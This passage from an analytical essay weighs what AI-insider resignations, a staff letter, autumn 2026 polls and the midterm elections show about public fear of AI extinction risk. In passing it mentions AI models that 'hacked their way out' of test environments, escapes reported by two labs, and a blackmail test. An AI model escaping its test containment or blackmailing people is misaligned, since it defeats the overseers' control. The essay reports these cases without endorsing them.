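Axios' reporters talked with dozens of people at the AI companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". A change over months is better evidence than opinions gathered at one moment. However, these people work in the same few buildings and read each other's posts, so they may have become alarmed for the same reason. Axios admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. These views are compatible, because evidence that nobody can check should still count for something, though less than evidence that anyone can check.

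Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If that is accurate, it could be because they see more. It could also be because the founders of these companies went into AI out of existing worry about it, or because people with more shares have more reason to talk up the technology. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what the senior staff believed when they joined.

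Readers also risk counting the same event twice. Marks cited AI models that had "hacked their way out" of test environments as evidence of danger, and Coxon told Axios that the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such escapes during the summer, about a week apart according to PBS. Someone who already became more worried because of the Hugging Face incident has no reason to become more worried again when an insider mentions it, unless the insider knows more about it than the public does.

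### Those who resign and those who remain

The leading AI companies employ thousands of people, so it is unsurprising that some quit in alarm, though each resignation attracts attention partly because it seems rare. If the companies had 5,000 researchers, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if AI were safe, the chance of at least one such resignation that year would be more than 99%. At least one resignation is therefore almost as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, which means the likelihood ratio is very close to 1. It would be more useful to know how many of the researchers have resigned and whether the rate is rising.

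The most informative protest of 2026 may therefore have been a quieter one in July, when more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Concern has to be much more widespread to produce 1,100 signatures than to produce one resignation. But the signers gave up much less than Coxon did by resigning, and they asked for a way to slow down without asserting any particular chance of extinction.

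Bengio's advice would make future evidence from insiders harder to interpret. If worried staff follow it and leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if the technology has not changed. Christiano instead joined OpenAI's board to work on the problem. Which of them is right depends mostly on how much influence a worried insider has, but departures also leave the public less informed, because people who leave can no longer report what the newest models do.

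Silence from current employees can mislead in the same way. Bot Mutiny also mentions a report in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and no reporter has linked the dismissals to Robinson's departure. Still, employees who see colleagues dismissed over their handling of information will probably be more careful about what they say, whether their news is good or bad.

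The OECD monitor that had classified the blackmail test as a hazard also has an entry for Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The resignation is news about AI risk, but it expressed an opinion about danger and was not itself a dangerous event.

### Why this warning travelled

Lichtenberg compares the audiences for three resignation posts with much the same message. Leike's drew 6.1 million views in 2024. The post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million in a few days, although he was less senior than Leike. Views are a poor measure of persuasion, but the content of the posts doesn't explain such a large difference.

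Lichtenberg's first explanation is that Americans had already turned against the industry for other reasons. Several pollsters found that opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Hinton did not have an audience like this in 2023, when most people were still amazed by ChatGPT.

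The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a trivial accident of timing may start it. The 100 million views are therefore no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

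Lichtenberg gives little weight to two other differences: the Hugging Face break-in had happened in the meantime, and Hubinger's confirmation made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, add that the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week, which drew more attention. All of these causes operated at once, so nobody can say how large the audience would have been without any one of them.

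Some commentators were more angry than frightened. The computer scientist Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. On this reading, an employee who believes the 10% figure and keeps working is admitting to wrongdoing. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained about "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

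### "Hoax" and "guardrails"

American politicians on the left and the right responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, pressed for a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A hoax requires an intent to deceive. Coxon gave up shares, and many university scientists with no product to sell signed the 2023 statement. Both facts are good evidence against such an intent. Trump could more defensibly have said that the insiders were sincere but mistaken.

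Trump's tone later changed more than his policy did. In early October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he said that he didn't mind "guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation. He may have changed his tone in response to the insiders, the polls, the election or something else.

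### What the autumn polls measured

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the month after Coxon's post. On 16 September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The fullest figures come from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey reported in the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

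| Poll | Date | What people were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
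| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These results show that worry was widespread in September and October, but they can't show that the warnings caused it. That would require asking the same question before and after the warnings. Only two of the results have an earlier figure for comparison, and neither changed much. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39%. Each poll has a margin of error of three points, which makes the margin for the difference about four, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found the balance between harm and good "little changed" since March, although the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation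 both happened in between.

The warnings may still have had an effect. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life, and there is no March figure for the survival question to compare with. Many may also have been worried already, as AAA's respondents were about self-driving cars before the Cruise crash. But headlines such as Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) imply a recent change that the polls don't establish and a stronger emotion than they measured.

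The wording of the survival question also makes it easy to express concern. Someone who sees a 1% chance that future AI could "potentially" threaten humanity might well be somewhat concerned, and so might someone who sees a 50% chance. Sceptical and worried forecasters in the 2023 study could easily have given the same answer. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, whereas Hubinger and Christiano worried most about loss of control.

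Since 73% of the public were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 47% must have been in both groups. These people share a fear that several of those leaders have expressed, but they distrust the leaders. Perhaps they discount what executives say and worry for other reasons. Or they may believe the warning and distrust executives for continuing to build a product that the executives themselves say might kill everyone. In the experiments on industry funding, people distrusted a company that might hide bad news. Here the companies' staff were announcing bad news, which could make them seem both honest and irresponsible.

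Concern about AI may be becoming more partisan. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. A year earlier, Eom and colleagues had found the two parties almost equally likely to call AI risky for society. The questions differ, so this may not be a real change. But if Republicans came to associate concern about AI with Democrats, people on each side might start judging AI experts by their conclusions, as Kahan and his co-authors found for climate change.

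### Did the warnings mobilize anyone?

The 2025 study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that existential risk was the least effective subject for mobilizing people. That finding got a rough test outside the laboratory in autumn 2026, when experts' warnings of extinction reached a very large audience two months before the midterm elections of 3 November.

If mobilizing means getting attention, the study's conclusion looks too pessimistic. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Senators who had rarely discussed extinction began discussing it within days. The study tested how ordinary people respond to written messages, so it could not have shown how politicians would react to public confirmation from a company's own alignment lead.

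The voting fits the study better. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, reports that exit polls showed voters were angry about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and also resented the government's support for big technology companies. Candidates who won on AI mostly talked about data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new ones, and in Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a senator he called "the face of data centers". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, and judges that AI did not otherwise seem to decide people's votes, except in certain local races.

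One poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) seems to point the other way, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so a voter worried only about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. Voters could also name several major factors, and more of them named corruption, the cost of living and Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, though their organization campaigns on extinction risk and might have liked to claim a victory.

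The insiders also probably did not create the opposition to data centres, which had reached a majority by March, four months before the Hugging Face incident and six months before Coxon resigned. Local anger over power bills may instead have made the public more receptive to the extinction warnings. The elections were still an unfair test in one respect, because people could often vote directly against a data centre, but no ballot measure addressed superintelligence.
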